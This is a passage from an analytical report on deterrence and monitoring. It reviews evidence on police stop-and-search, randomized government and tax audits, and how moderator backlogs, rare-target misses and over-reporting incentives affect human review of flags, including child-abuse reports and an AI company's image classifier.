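The interval runs from about 10 to 70 searches per crime, and the weekly model gives about 40. Leaving out drug offences and drug searches halved the percentage effect but also removed about half of all searches, so the figure stayed at about 18 searches per crime.

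These figures assume that the searches caused the reduction, and most of the crimes counted are not violent. For non-domestic violence, the monthly estimate was a statistically insignificant reduction of 0.14%, or one offence for every 220 extra searches. Ambulance calls for stab, gunshot and other weapon wounds showed no significant effect either. The clearest result was for drug offences, which fell by 1.85% after a 10% increase in searches. People may have used fewer drugs, hidden them better or moved to another borough. Tiratelli and colleagues warned that some of their significant results could be due to chance, because they tested many combinations of searches and crimes.

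They then looked separately at the surge in searches without suspicion between 2007 and 2011. Violence had already been declining across London, and the decline did not become significantly steeper. The standard error implies an interval from a decline about 40% steeper to almost no decline, so this test could not have detected a moderate benefit.

### A surge after a murder in Newcastle

In 2019, Northumbria Police surged its use of stop and search after a lawyer was murdered in the centre of Newcastle, in northern England. Braakmann (2022), in *Does stop and search reduce crime?*, found that the surge doubled or tripled searches on streets close to the murder. Because a single murder triggered the surge, it was not simply a response to a general rise in crime.

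According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a policing research centre's summary of the study, Braakmann compared the postcode district where searches increased with six surrounding districts, over the 19 months before the surge and the six months after. He also used the surge as an instrumental variable for the number of searches. Property crime and drug offences changed as little as violent and weapons crime, and antisocial behaviour declined only in some versions of the analysis.

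Most of the searches were for drugs and they rarely led to an arrest or a seizure, which is one reason to attribute that decline to police presence rather than to the searches. A publicised murder can also change behaviour by itself, for example by keeping people away from the city centre at night. The surge is therefore weak evidence about what searches for knives would achieve in an area with many stabbings.

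### London after the 2014 cut

In 2013, police inspectors reported that 27% of search records in England and Wales did not contain reasonable grounds. The government criticised the misuse of searches and introduced a voluntary scheme to improve them. Searches in London fell by 66% from May 2014 and rose by 55% from January 2018. *Did More Stop and Search by Police Cause Less Knife Injury in London?* (Piquero and Sherman, 2025) used both changes to study 4.3 million searches and 58,503 knife injuries between 2008 and 2023.

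They estimate that the fall led to 44 more knife murders and 1,276 more knife injuries than expected, and that the later rise led to 27 fewer injuries a month. They also predict that returning to the 2008–2011 rate of 45,000 searches a month would prevent about 30 knife murders a year. The average over the whole period was about 23,500 searches a month. If the prediction is relative to that average, police would have to make about 8,600 extra searches for each murder prevented.

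Crime moved in the opposite direction to searches both times, and knife injuries in public are a more suitable outcome than the broad category of violence in Tiratelli and colleagues' study. But the comparison is between periods in one city, and "more than expected" means more than the earlier pattern would predict. Anything else that increased knife violence after 2014 would look like an effect of the cut. Searches also fell sharply in the rest of the country, so a rise in knife crime there would be consistent with either the fall in searches or another cause.

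The disagreement with the earlier London studies comes partly from differences in method. Tiratelli and colleagues removed every change shared by all boroughs, which keeps other citywide causes of crime from distorting the estimate but would also remove any citywide deterrence from searches. Piquero and Sherman kept the citywide changes, so they risk attributing too much of the change in crime to searches. The study by Tiratelli and colleagues also ended in November 2014, only months after the large cut in searches began.

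StopWatch, which campaigns against the overuse of searches, argues in *Doing violence to data* (2025) that police may not have recorded knife injuries consistently over 15 years, and that annual homicide counts are small enough to change sharply by chance. The first objection is serious, but recording practices would have had to change at about the same times as the searches to produce both results. StopWatch also notes that most searches are for drugs, and only 1% of drug searches find an offensive weapon. This weakens the case for expanding searches of every kind, though a low hit rate does not rule out deterrence.

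Searches in London have since fallen again. The Justice Gap, a law magazine, reports 118,688 searches in the year to 4 January 2025, about 34,000 fewer than the year before, while knife crime rose. In *The Times*, Woode (2025) reports 11,116 searches in the month to 4 April 2025, about a quarter of the 2008–2011 level. Officers said they lacked the confidence to search people because a complaint could ruin their careers. If officers who fear complaints also patrol less actively, the fall in searches may partly be a proxy for a wider withdrawal from active policing.

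### New York after 2013

New York's experience is the strongest reason to doubt that a large fall in stops must increase violence. Smith and Burch (2025) point out in *Generalized Stop and Frisk is Not the Answer* that New York police recorded around 57,000 stops a month at the 2011 peak, more than police in London, a city of similar size, recorded at their busiest. In 2017, New York police recorded fewer than 12,000 stops in the whole year. Murders fell from 515 in 2011 to 292 in 2017.

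Crime had been falling in New York for two decades, so murders might have fallen even further if the stops had continued. Tebes and Fagan's comparison within the city is more useful evidence. It found that serious crime did not rise more where stops had fallen most. Officers may also have left some stops unreported, in which case stops fell by less than the records show.

Murders in New York rose by almost half in 2020, but stops had already been rare for years, and murders rose sharply across the United States. The NYCLU counted about 25,000 stops in 2024, the most since 2014. Murders were declining again by then, both in the city and nationally. Someone who looked only at New York's figures could easily credit the extra stops with a decline that many other cities shared.

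In the winter of 2014–15, New York police sharply reduced stops, summonses and arrests for minor offences for about seven weeks, during a dispute with the mayor and after a gunman killed two officers. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that civilian complaints of major crimes such as burglary and serious assault fell by about 3% to 6% during the slowdown. They concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws may provoke more serious crime.

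That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Complaints may have fallen because people were less willing to call the police, not because there was less crime. The slowdown also affected several kinds of enforcement at once, while officers continued to answer emergency calls, so we can't separate out the effect of stops. It is still evidence against the claim that any pause in low-level enforcement quickly causes a surge in serious crime. But seven weeks may be too short for people to notice that carrying a weapon has become less risky.

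### Chicago in 2016

In Chicago, by contrast, homicides rose from 480 in 2015 to 754 in 2016. Recorded street stops had fallen by about 80% around the start of 2016, when the police began using a longer form for each stop under an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois.

Cassell and Fowles (2018), in *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike?*, attributed the spike to the fall in police stops. They used regression models to relate monthly homicides and shootings to the number of stops and other possible causes. They estimated that the fall led to about 236 additional homicides and over 1,100 additional shootings in 2016. They said no other explanation fitted the timing as well.

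Critics, including the ACLU of Illinois, pointed to New York, where a similar fall in stops did not lead to such a rise. Cassell and Fowles replied that guns account for a larger share of killings in Chicago, so searches for guns may matter more there. This is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two cities, but they did not offer a test of it.

The drop in stops also coincided with other events that may have affected crime. In late November 2015, the city released a video of an officer shooting Laquan McDonald, a Black teenager, 16 times. Protests followed, the mayor dismissed the head of the police, and the federal government opened an investigation. Officers may have become less active in ways that stop counts do not capture, and residents may have become less willing to help them solve shootings. A regression with monthly data from one city is unlikely to separate these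 effects from the effect of fewer stops, since they all began within weeks of one another.

The stop counts may overstate how much stops and searches fell. The longer form gave officers a reason to leave some stops unrecorded, and traffic stops rose sharply after 2015, so some searches may have moved from pavements to cars. Homicides fell back to around 500 by 2019, although street stops remained far below their earlier level, so Chicago probably did not need the old number of stops to keep homicides at the 2015 level. The sudden change may still have contributed to the rise in 2016, perhaps because police had nothing ready to replace the stops.

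### Why the findings differ

One likely reason is the type of stop. BLUNT 2 mainly added searches without individual suspicion, while New York's cuts removed many stops with a very low chance of finding a weapon. We can learn little from either about stops based on strong evidence, the only kind associated with a consistent fall in crime during Operation Impact. In 2019, the Home Office decided to relax the rules for Section 60 searches, which don't require individual suspicion. Its evaluation found no robust evidence of a fall in serious violence, according to Criminal Justice Alliance's *Home office evaluation confirms serious flaws in Section 60 stop and search*, a statement by a campaigning network.

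Between 2023 and 2025, four English police forces also tried court orders that let officers search certain convicted offenders in public at any time without suspicion. StopWatch reports that the Home Office's evaluation found no effect on violent reoffending, and that only 0.3% of these searches found a weapon. The pilot tested whether searches deter the people searched, so it could not show whether they deter anyone else.

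The starting number of stops matters too. When San Diego suspended stops in one police beat in the 1970s, the kinds of crime that stops might suppress rose significantly there but did not change significantly in the two beats where stops continued. McCandless and colleagues suggest that some stops may deter more crime than none, with little or no gain beyond a certain level. London's boroughs already had regular weapons searches before BLUNT 2, and New York had so many stops that it could cut most of them and still have thousands. This would make San Diego's result compatible with New York's, but nobody has established the level beyond which more stops bring little or no benefit.

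Rises and falls in stops may not have equal and opposite effects. Tiratelli and colleagues cite research suggesting that offenders who are not caught lower their estimate of the risk, while those who are caught may not raise theirs by as much. A fall in stops could then increase crime even if an equally large rise would not reduce it. Other studies, however, have found that the two responses are closer in size.

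The consequences of cutting stops also depend on what officers do with the time. One officer might give up doubtful stops but keep walking the same streets, while another stays in the car because of a scandal. Both would look the same in a table of stops per month.

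## Can audits that rarely find anything still deter wrongdoing?

Auditors have sometimes chosen whom to check by lottery, so their records give clearer evidence on deterrence than records of police stops do.

### Why a lack of hits is ambiguous

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 grants a year and audits 100 of them at random. On average, the auditors catch one person misusing a grant every two years. Any of these three invented situations would produce that result:

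| | Misuse if there were no audits | Misuse with audits | Share of misuse auditors recognise | Hits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits deter people | 100 | 5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Auditors miss most misuse | 100 | 100 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Few people want to cheat | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.5 |

The hit rate is 0.5% in every row, but the audits prevent 95 cases of misuse a year in the top row and none in the others. A director who abolished the audits because they found so little might save money or cause a twentyfold increase in misuse.

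The agency can test how well its auditors detect misuse by planting some in the files and counting how much they find. To learn whether audits deter misuse or people would be honest anyway, it has to audit some places less than others and compare the amount of misuse. The number of hits is a poor measure of that amount, because halving the audits halves the hits even if nobody changes their behaviour. The agency needs equally thorough random audits of both sets of places at the end, or a measure of misuse that does not come from the audits.

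### The deterrence condition

Take someone who would gain G from an offence and lose L if punished. L includes repaying the gain, as well as any fine, lost job or disgrace. If this person cares only about average gains and losses, the offence is not worthwhile when

chance of punishment × L > G

The chance of punishment is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the auditors find proof, times the chance that someone acts on it. If the gain from wrongdoing is $1,000, the chance of an audit is 10%, and proof and punishment always follow, the loss from punishment, L, has to exceed $10,000 to outweigh the gain. If auditors find proof in only half of the cases and the authorities punish only a fifth of those, the chance of punishment falls to 1%, and L has to exceed $100,000.

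This condition does not include the hit rate. An offender's risk depends on the share of offenders that auditors catch, not on how many honest people they check. If nine in ten offenders stopped offending, the hit rate of random audits would fall by nine-tenths, but each remaining offender would face the same risk.

Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. They have to take the audits seriously and learn about them early enough to act differently. Secret audits can catch offenders, but they deter nobody until people find out about them.

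### Village roads in Indonesia

The experiment in Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) met these requirements. It covered 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a dirt road with government money. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, Olken raised this to 100%. Villagers there learned of the coming audit at a meeting before construction began, and the audit agency confirmed it by letter. Auditors also visited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction to show the threat was real.

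Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village said it had spent and what the road should have cost. Olken used four short test roads to allow for materials lost in normal construction.

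About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in those that expected an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Comparing villages only within the groups used for the random draw shrinks it to 4.8 points, though that method effectively discards about a quarter of the groups. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was about 9 points by either method and statistically significant.

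The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Most villages had not yet received their audit when the engineers measured the roads, and the effect was no larger in villages that auditors had already visited.

The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or improper tendering. They found almost nothing that could support a prosecution. The hit rate was 90% or close to zero, depending on what counts as a hit, and neither figure measures how much theft the audits prevented.

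The shortage of proof also helps explain why almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Village officials had more to fear from disgrace, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Olken estimates that the audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

In a separate part of the experiment, Olken sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the share of money missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Having more people watch does little if nobody acts on what they see, and across all the villages, only 3% of these meetings led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding repayment.

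The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Auditing half or a quarter of the villages might have been better value, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of audits and deterrence may not. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it can't show which rate is best.

### Audit lotteries in Brazil

Between 2003 and early 2015, Brazil's federal government audited 1,949 municipalities chosen by public lottery. A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3% in a single lottery and ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% over a mayor's four-year term, depending on the state.

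*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities audited in the same lottery, some of which had also been picked in an earlier one. Chance decided which municipalities had been audited before, and auditors inspected both groups in the same way.

In 983 audits between 2006 and 2013, auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 13%). Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, did not clearly change. This suggests that mayors were responding to the risk of punishment, not just learning to keep better records.

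Avis and colleagues found no sign that mayors switched between embezzlement, rigged contracts and inflated invoices, or moved spending to areas where corruption is harder to detect. This makes it less likely that mayors learned to hide corruption instead of committing less of it, but doesn't rule it out, because auditors can count only the corruption they find.

The 7.9% is the additional effect of having gone through an audit, not the effect of the whole programme, because both groups knew about the lotteries. Going through an audit probably made the risk seem more real. Mayors could not easily work out that risk, as the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. An audit also increased the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by about 20%.

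Zamboni and Litschig tested the effect of the risk of being audited in another Brazilian experiment, summarised by Avis and colleagues. The audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

News of audits elsewhere mattered too. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no such effect in those without local media. Radio stations weren't placed at random, but the difference remained after Avis and colleagues allowed the effect to vary with income, education and urban population. This is good evidence that audits deter people only if they hear about them.

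### Tax audits in Denmark and the United States

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The earlier audits substantially increased self-reported income. The letters also increased it, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit, as the deterrence condition predicts.

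The Danish data also show that a check can leave almost no evasion to find. Third parties such as employers report about 95% of all income directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who leaves this income out is easy to catch. According to *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on only 0.3% of it, compared with 37% of the income that only they reported, which puts the overall rate at roughly 2%.

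An auditor who examined only wages would find very little evasion, probably because employers report wages to the tax authority. The low rate of evasion would therefore be a bad reason to stop collecting those reports. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also attributes the low rate more to these reports than to moral reluctance to cheat. However, this evidence comes from comparing kinds of income, and people were not randomly assigned to earn one kind or the other.

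In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated the revenue from audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Trostle (2023), in *Costs and benefits of tax audits*, explains that they studied in-person audits. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), two of the study's economists, report that each dollar spent on audits initially raised $2.17 on average.

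Boning and colleagues measured the later effect using audits that the IRS had assigned at random. The additional tax that audited people paid in later years was at least three times what the audit itself raised, so counting only the money recovered in audits would miss at least three-quarters of the total. With later payments included, an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

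Some of the later revenue may not come from deterrence. A taxpayer who has mistakenly claimed a deduction every year will pay more once an auditor explains the rule. But the estimate leaves out anyone who pays more because a friend or business partner was audited.

### What random audits add to targeted ones

Agencies usually audit the cases that look most suspicious, because this gives a higher hit rate. But targeted audits alone cannot show how much wrongdoing there is, or how much of it the targeting misses.

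Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns, audits the 2,000 most suspicious and finds evasion in 600 of them, a hit rate of 30%. It then audits a random 1,000 of the other 98,000 and finds evasion in 20. This 2% hit rate implies about 1,960 evaders among those 98,000 returns. The base rate is therefore about 2.6%, and the targeted audits catch about 23% of evaders. With 20 hits, the estimate is rough, and the true number of missed evaders could easily be anywhere from 1,200 to 3,000. The estimate would also be too low if the auditors missed some evasion in the returns they checked.

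Random sampling works less well for very rare harms. If one tax return in 100,000 involved a serious fraud, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. The tax office could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which it may have known already. Companies that sample the unflagged activity of AI agents face the same difficulty.

Targeted audits put more pressure on the people most likely to offend, but someone who learns what looks suspicious can avoid being selected. Random audits leave everyone at some risk. An agency can do both by spending most of its budget on suspicious cases and the rest on cases chosen at random. Random selection also lets researchers measure deterrence, which is why the Brazilian, Danish and American studies all used it.

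Extra audits are not always less productive than earlier ones. The extra police stops in New York probably were. But US tax audits fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, and Boning and colleagues found that the marginal audits raised about as much revenue as the average audit. The marginal audits also cost less because of economies of scale, so their return was higher.

### Where the results may not apply

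None of the four studies tested audits that almost never found anything. Brazilian auditors found more than two acts of corruption for every inspection task, and American audits recovered more than they cost. The Indonesian experiment shows that audits can deter theft when prosecution is very unlikely, but the auditors still found problems in most villages and announced them publicly. If years pass without a known case, people may stop believing in the threat, even if the auditors would catch them.

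The people in these studies also had time to think, because officials who overcharge for gravel or mayors who rig a contract have to plan ahead and produce paperwork. A man who stabs someone during an argument has probably not estimated his chance of arrest, so doubling that chance may not change what he does. The studies offer little guidance on offences committed in anger, panic or a mental health crisis.

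Offenders may also switch to wrongdoing that auditors don't check. In the Indonesian villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head about 14 points more likely. Overall, about 30% of households had such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs, so some officials may have replaced theft with favouritism. Olken notes, however, that they may have considered their relatives more reliable workers.

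A village cannot move its road to avoid an audit, and a mayor cannot easily take his schemes to another town, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages can open an account with another company in minutes. If a company announces stricter checks and then finds less fraud, it cannot tell from its own records whether it reduced fraud or only sent it to a competitor.

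## What happens to human review when there are too many flags?

Many monitors rely on people to separate hits from false alarms. The earlier calculation for the chatbot company assumed that moderators read all 10,009 flagged conversations on the day they arrived and made no mistakes. A real team may not have time to read them all, and reviewers who almost never find a real case may overlook one when it appears.

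### How a backlog grows

If the moderators can read only 9,000 conversations a day, they fall behind by 1,009 a day. The table shows what happens if they always read the oldest flag first.

| Days since the shortfall began | Conversations waiting | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009 | under 3 hours |
| 30 | 30,270 | 3.4 days |
| 180 | 181,620 | 20 days |
| 365 | 368,285 | 41 days |

The team reviews 90% of the flags it receives, so after a year every new flag waits about six weeks. About 330 of the waiting conversations come from users who are planning to hurt someone. Hiring enough people to read 10,009 conversations a day would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it, so new flags would still wait 37 days. To clear the backlog within three months, the team would have to read about 14,100 a day.

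Queues also form when a team has enough time on average, because flags arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. In the standard model of a single reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is

review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes five minutes on average, a flag waits 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 45 minutes at 90%, and more than eight hours at 99%. A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also climb steeply as the team approaches full capacity. A manager who sees idle moderators and cuts the team until everyone is always busy will therefore create long delays.

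### Sorting the queue

Moderators can reach urgent cases sooner by reading the highest-scoring flags first. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring flags each day include seven of the nine harmful conversations. Moderators who start with those flags reach all seven the same day. That leaves 7,000 reviews for the other 8,009 flags, so after a year the other two harmful conversations wait about 53 days instead of 41. This is a large improvement overall, and it requires no extra staff.

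If moderators rank every flag and always take the highest one left, they will never reach the lowest-ranked tenth. This in effect raises the company's threshold without anyone deciding to. The company would do better to raise the threshold openly and check a random sample of the conversations it no longer reviews. Otherwise, it may keep counting those conversations as "flagged for review".

The best order for reviewing flags depends on the chance that a review will prevent harm, how severe the harm would be, how long the review takes and how soon the warning is needed. A ten-minute review with a 1 in 100 chance of preventing $10,000 of harm is worth $10 a minute, while a one-minute review with a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the same harm is worth $20 a minute. A warning about an attack planned for tomorrow is useless in two days, but a warning about a fraud that will run for months is still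 worth almost as much. Some tools rank cases only by likelihood. Google's classifier for images of child abuse, for example, assigns review priority by how likely an image is to show abuse, according to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*. This may put a picture that has circulated for 20 years ahead of a less certain match that shows a child who is still in danger.

Sorting cases by urgency fails when too many count as urgent. If moderators are blamed whenever a case they marked as routine turns out badly, they have a reason to mark doubtful cases as urgent. Once they mark more than 9,000 cases a day as urgent, the urgent queue also builds up a backlog.

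### People miss more when targets are rare

Even a moderator with plenty of time can miss a harmful case. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, like the contents of a suitcase in an airport scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up looking sooner when tools were rare.

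Some of these misses may have been slips of the hand. After pressing "no" dozens of times, a person may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, and the effect of rarity disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated this with more realistic baggage images, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Slips of the hand therefore explain the effect better in simple displays than in cluttered ones.

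In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than one case in a hundred is a cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these mammograms, but only 12% when they read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because the readers were experts doing their usual job, although the test also differed from clinic work in other ways.

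In an earlier radiology experiment, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal cases between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, they measured accuracy across all possible thresholds for calling a case abnormal, so people who were just as good at telling cases apart but demanded more evidence before saying "yes" would get the same score and still miss more. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that demanding more evidence explains much of the rise in misses when targets are rare, because false alarms fall as misses rise.

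### Does this apply to reading case files?

The share of harmful cases that matters to a moderator is the share in the review queue, which is the monitor's hit rate. In the chatbot example, that is 1 in 1,112, far below the share in any of these experiments. If moderators missed 30% of the harmful conversations, the company would prevent $63,000 of harm a day instead of $90,000, and its gain after paying for the reviews would fall from about $40,000 to about $13,000. If they missed more than 44%, the reviews would cost more than the harm they prevented.

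The 30% may not carry over to flag review, because looking for a shape in a cluttered picture is different from judging what a person meant. Reviewing a long conversation with one alarming sentence in the middle is probably similar to the visual task, since a bored reader may stop before reaching that sentence, but reviewing a short, explicit threat probably isn't.

In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used a task closer to a moderator's work. Participants handled emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and were worst at detecting the attacks when they made up only 1% of emails. This shows that the effect isn't limited to pictures, but the participants were not trained reviewers and the task was a simulation.

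Rarity can also have the opposite effect and make reviewers stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues had people judge research proposals as ethical or unethical. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals that they would have accepted before. Likewise, people counted more faces as threatening when threatening faces became rarer, and more dots as blue when blue dots became rarer. A moderator who sees fewer real threats might start to treat crude jokes as threats.

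Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who received feedback after each answer became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people without feedback became more willing to. Moderators seldom learn what a user did next, so they may be more likely to confirm flags on harmless cases than to miss harmful ones, though only a test on the actual queue can show whether they are.

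As with auditors, a company can test its moderators by planting cases with known answers. It needs many, because 20 give only a rough estimate, but it has to keep them rare among the cases moderators review, because planting too many would change the behaviour it wants to measure. Planted cases may also help moderators stay alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when the targets became rare again.

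### Banks and the "crying wolf" problem

A reviewer's workload also depends on the incentives of whoever sends the cases. The economist Takáts analysed this for money laundering in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, first published by the International Monetary Fund in 2007. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which decides what to investigate. The government fines a bank that fails to report a launderer, but it can't verify how strongly the bank suspected a customer when it filed a report.

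A simplified version of the bank's decision resembles the break-even formula. If a report costs c and the bank expects to pay a fine of F for each launderer it fails to report, the bank reports a transaction when the probability of laundering is above c ÷ F. A higher fine therefore leads the bank to report weaker cases.

In an invented example, a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.1% chance. Each report costs $100. The government can investigate 100 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

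| Expected fine per missed launderer | Lowest probability the bank reports | Reports | Launderers reported | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 40 | about 4 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 11,100 | 50 | about 0.5 |

With a very low fine, the bank reports nothing. As the fine rises, the bank reports more launderers but the government catches fewer, because the weak reports make the strong ones harder to find. A bank that reports almost everything also has little reason to examine its transactions carefully. Takáts proposed lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would undo the damage from the $10,000 fine by raising the bank's reporting threshold back to 10%.

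He cited evidence from the United States, where reports increased after the Patriot Act of 2001 raised penalties, while prosecutions for money laundering declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have moved to terrorism cases or other priorities in those years.

The volume has continued to grow. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 12,600 a day. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate how often reports are used, because an investigator can use one without contacting the bank.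 The institute also represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports.

The US Government Accountability Office (2020) instead asked investigators, and estimated that 72% of those at six federal agencies had used bank reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators may find some reports useful even if they never use most of them.

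They also note that the crying wolf model assumes investigators use reports to decide whom to investigate. An officer who already has a suspect can search the database by name, so weak reports do not get in the way. In the example, that officer could look up 50 launderers under the highest fine but only 20 under the $1,000 fine. Excess reports do the most damage when investigators rely on them to find suspects. Some banks also under-report despite large penalties. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle US cases over its failure to monitor and report suspicious transactions. Lowering every fine would be a mistake if some banks still do too little.

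### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they find, but doesn't require them to look for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to the police. Since 2024, a large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Companies face no similar penalty for sending too many reports, so they have the incentive to over-report that Takáts described. The incentive is weaker than it would be if they were fined for every missed case, because the fine applies only when a company knowingly fails to report.

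NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of this drop came from a change that let companies bundle related reports about one viral image. Counted by incident, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, which was still lower than in 2023.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of hits. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022. Police confirmed abuse material in 852 of them (20.3%), considered 409 (9.7%) actionable, and classified 471 (11.2%) as not being abuse material. A confirmed referral is not always actionable, because police may be unable to identify who sent the image.

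*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and staff at technology companies and NCMEC. Officers said they had too many reports and could not tell which were urgent. Two reports could look the same even though only one would lead to a person who was abusing a child. Many reports lacked basic information about the user or the offence, sometimes because companies had assigned too few engineers to their reporting systems.

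Companies can also make more work for the police by skipping human review. If a report doesn't state that an employee has looked at the file, US police may need a warrant to open it. Even when the image turns out to be harmless, getting the warrant can take an investigator much longer than the minute a moderator would have spent checking it.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 reports a day and 69% more than the 75,027 it counted in the same months of 2025. By comparison, the company typically referred only about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police on its own initiative, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*.

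The 69% increase does not mean that 69% more people abused the service. OpenAI may have gained users or improved its detection. It may also send several reports about the same user or image, and the total includes supplements it sends when it learns more about a serious case. When there is evidence that abuse is continuing, OpenAI investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplement for priority handling. These supplements give the police the kind of information that officers said they lacked, but they also raise the total, so a fall in reports would not necessarily be good news.

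### OpenAI's new image classifier

Software can recognise known abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints with a database, but new images have no fingerprint on file. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier that instead looks for visual signs of abuse and gives each image a score, which reviewers can use to decide what to look at first. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, according to the company, the classifier would cut the number of images needing review by 48% and find roughly the same number of abusive ones.

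If the hits stay the same and the flags fall to 52% of their previous number, the hit rate is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92. OpenAI's other claim, that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, is therefore the same result stated differently.

El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the new classifier's flags as previously unknown abuse material, in a test on images from real use. If that hit rate applies to the same comparison, the existing tool's hit rate was about 37%, and 1,000 of its flags would compare with the new classifier's as follows:

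| | Flags | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 1,000 | 374 | 626 | 37% |
| New classifier | 520 | 374 | 146 | 72% |
| If only false alarms fell by 48% | 700 | 374 | 326 | 53% |

False alarms fall by 77%, much more than total flags. The last row tests a different version of the claim, from UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which says that the classifier "falsely flags" 48% fewer images. If so, the hit rate would rise by less than half. It could nearly double only if almost all of the old flags had been wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a 72% hit rate after the change. The 48% therefore almost certainly refers to all flags.

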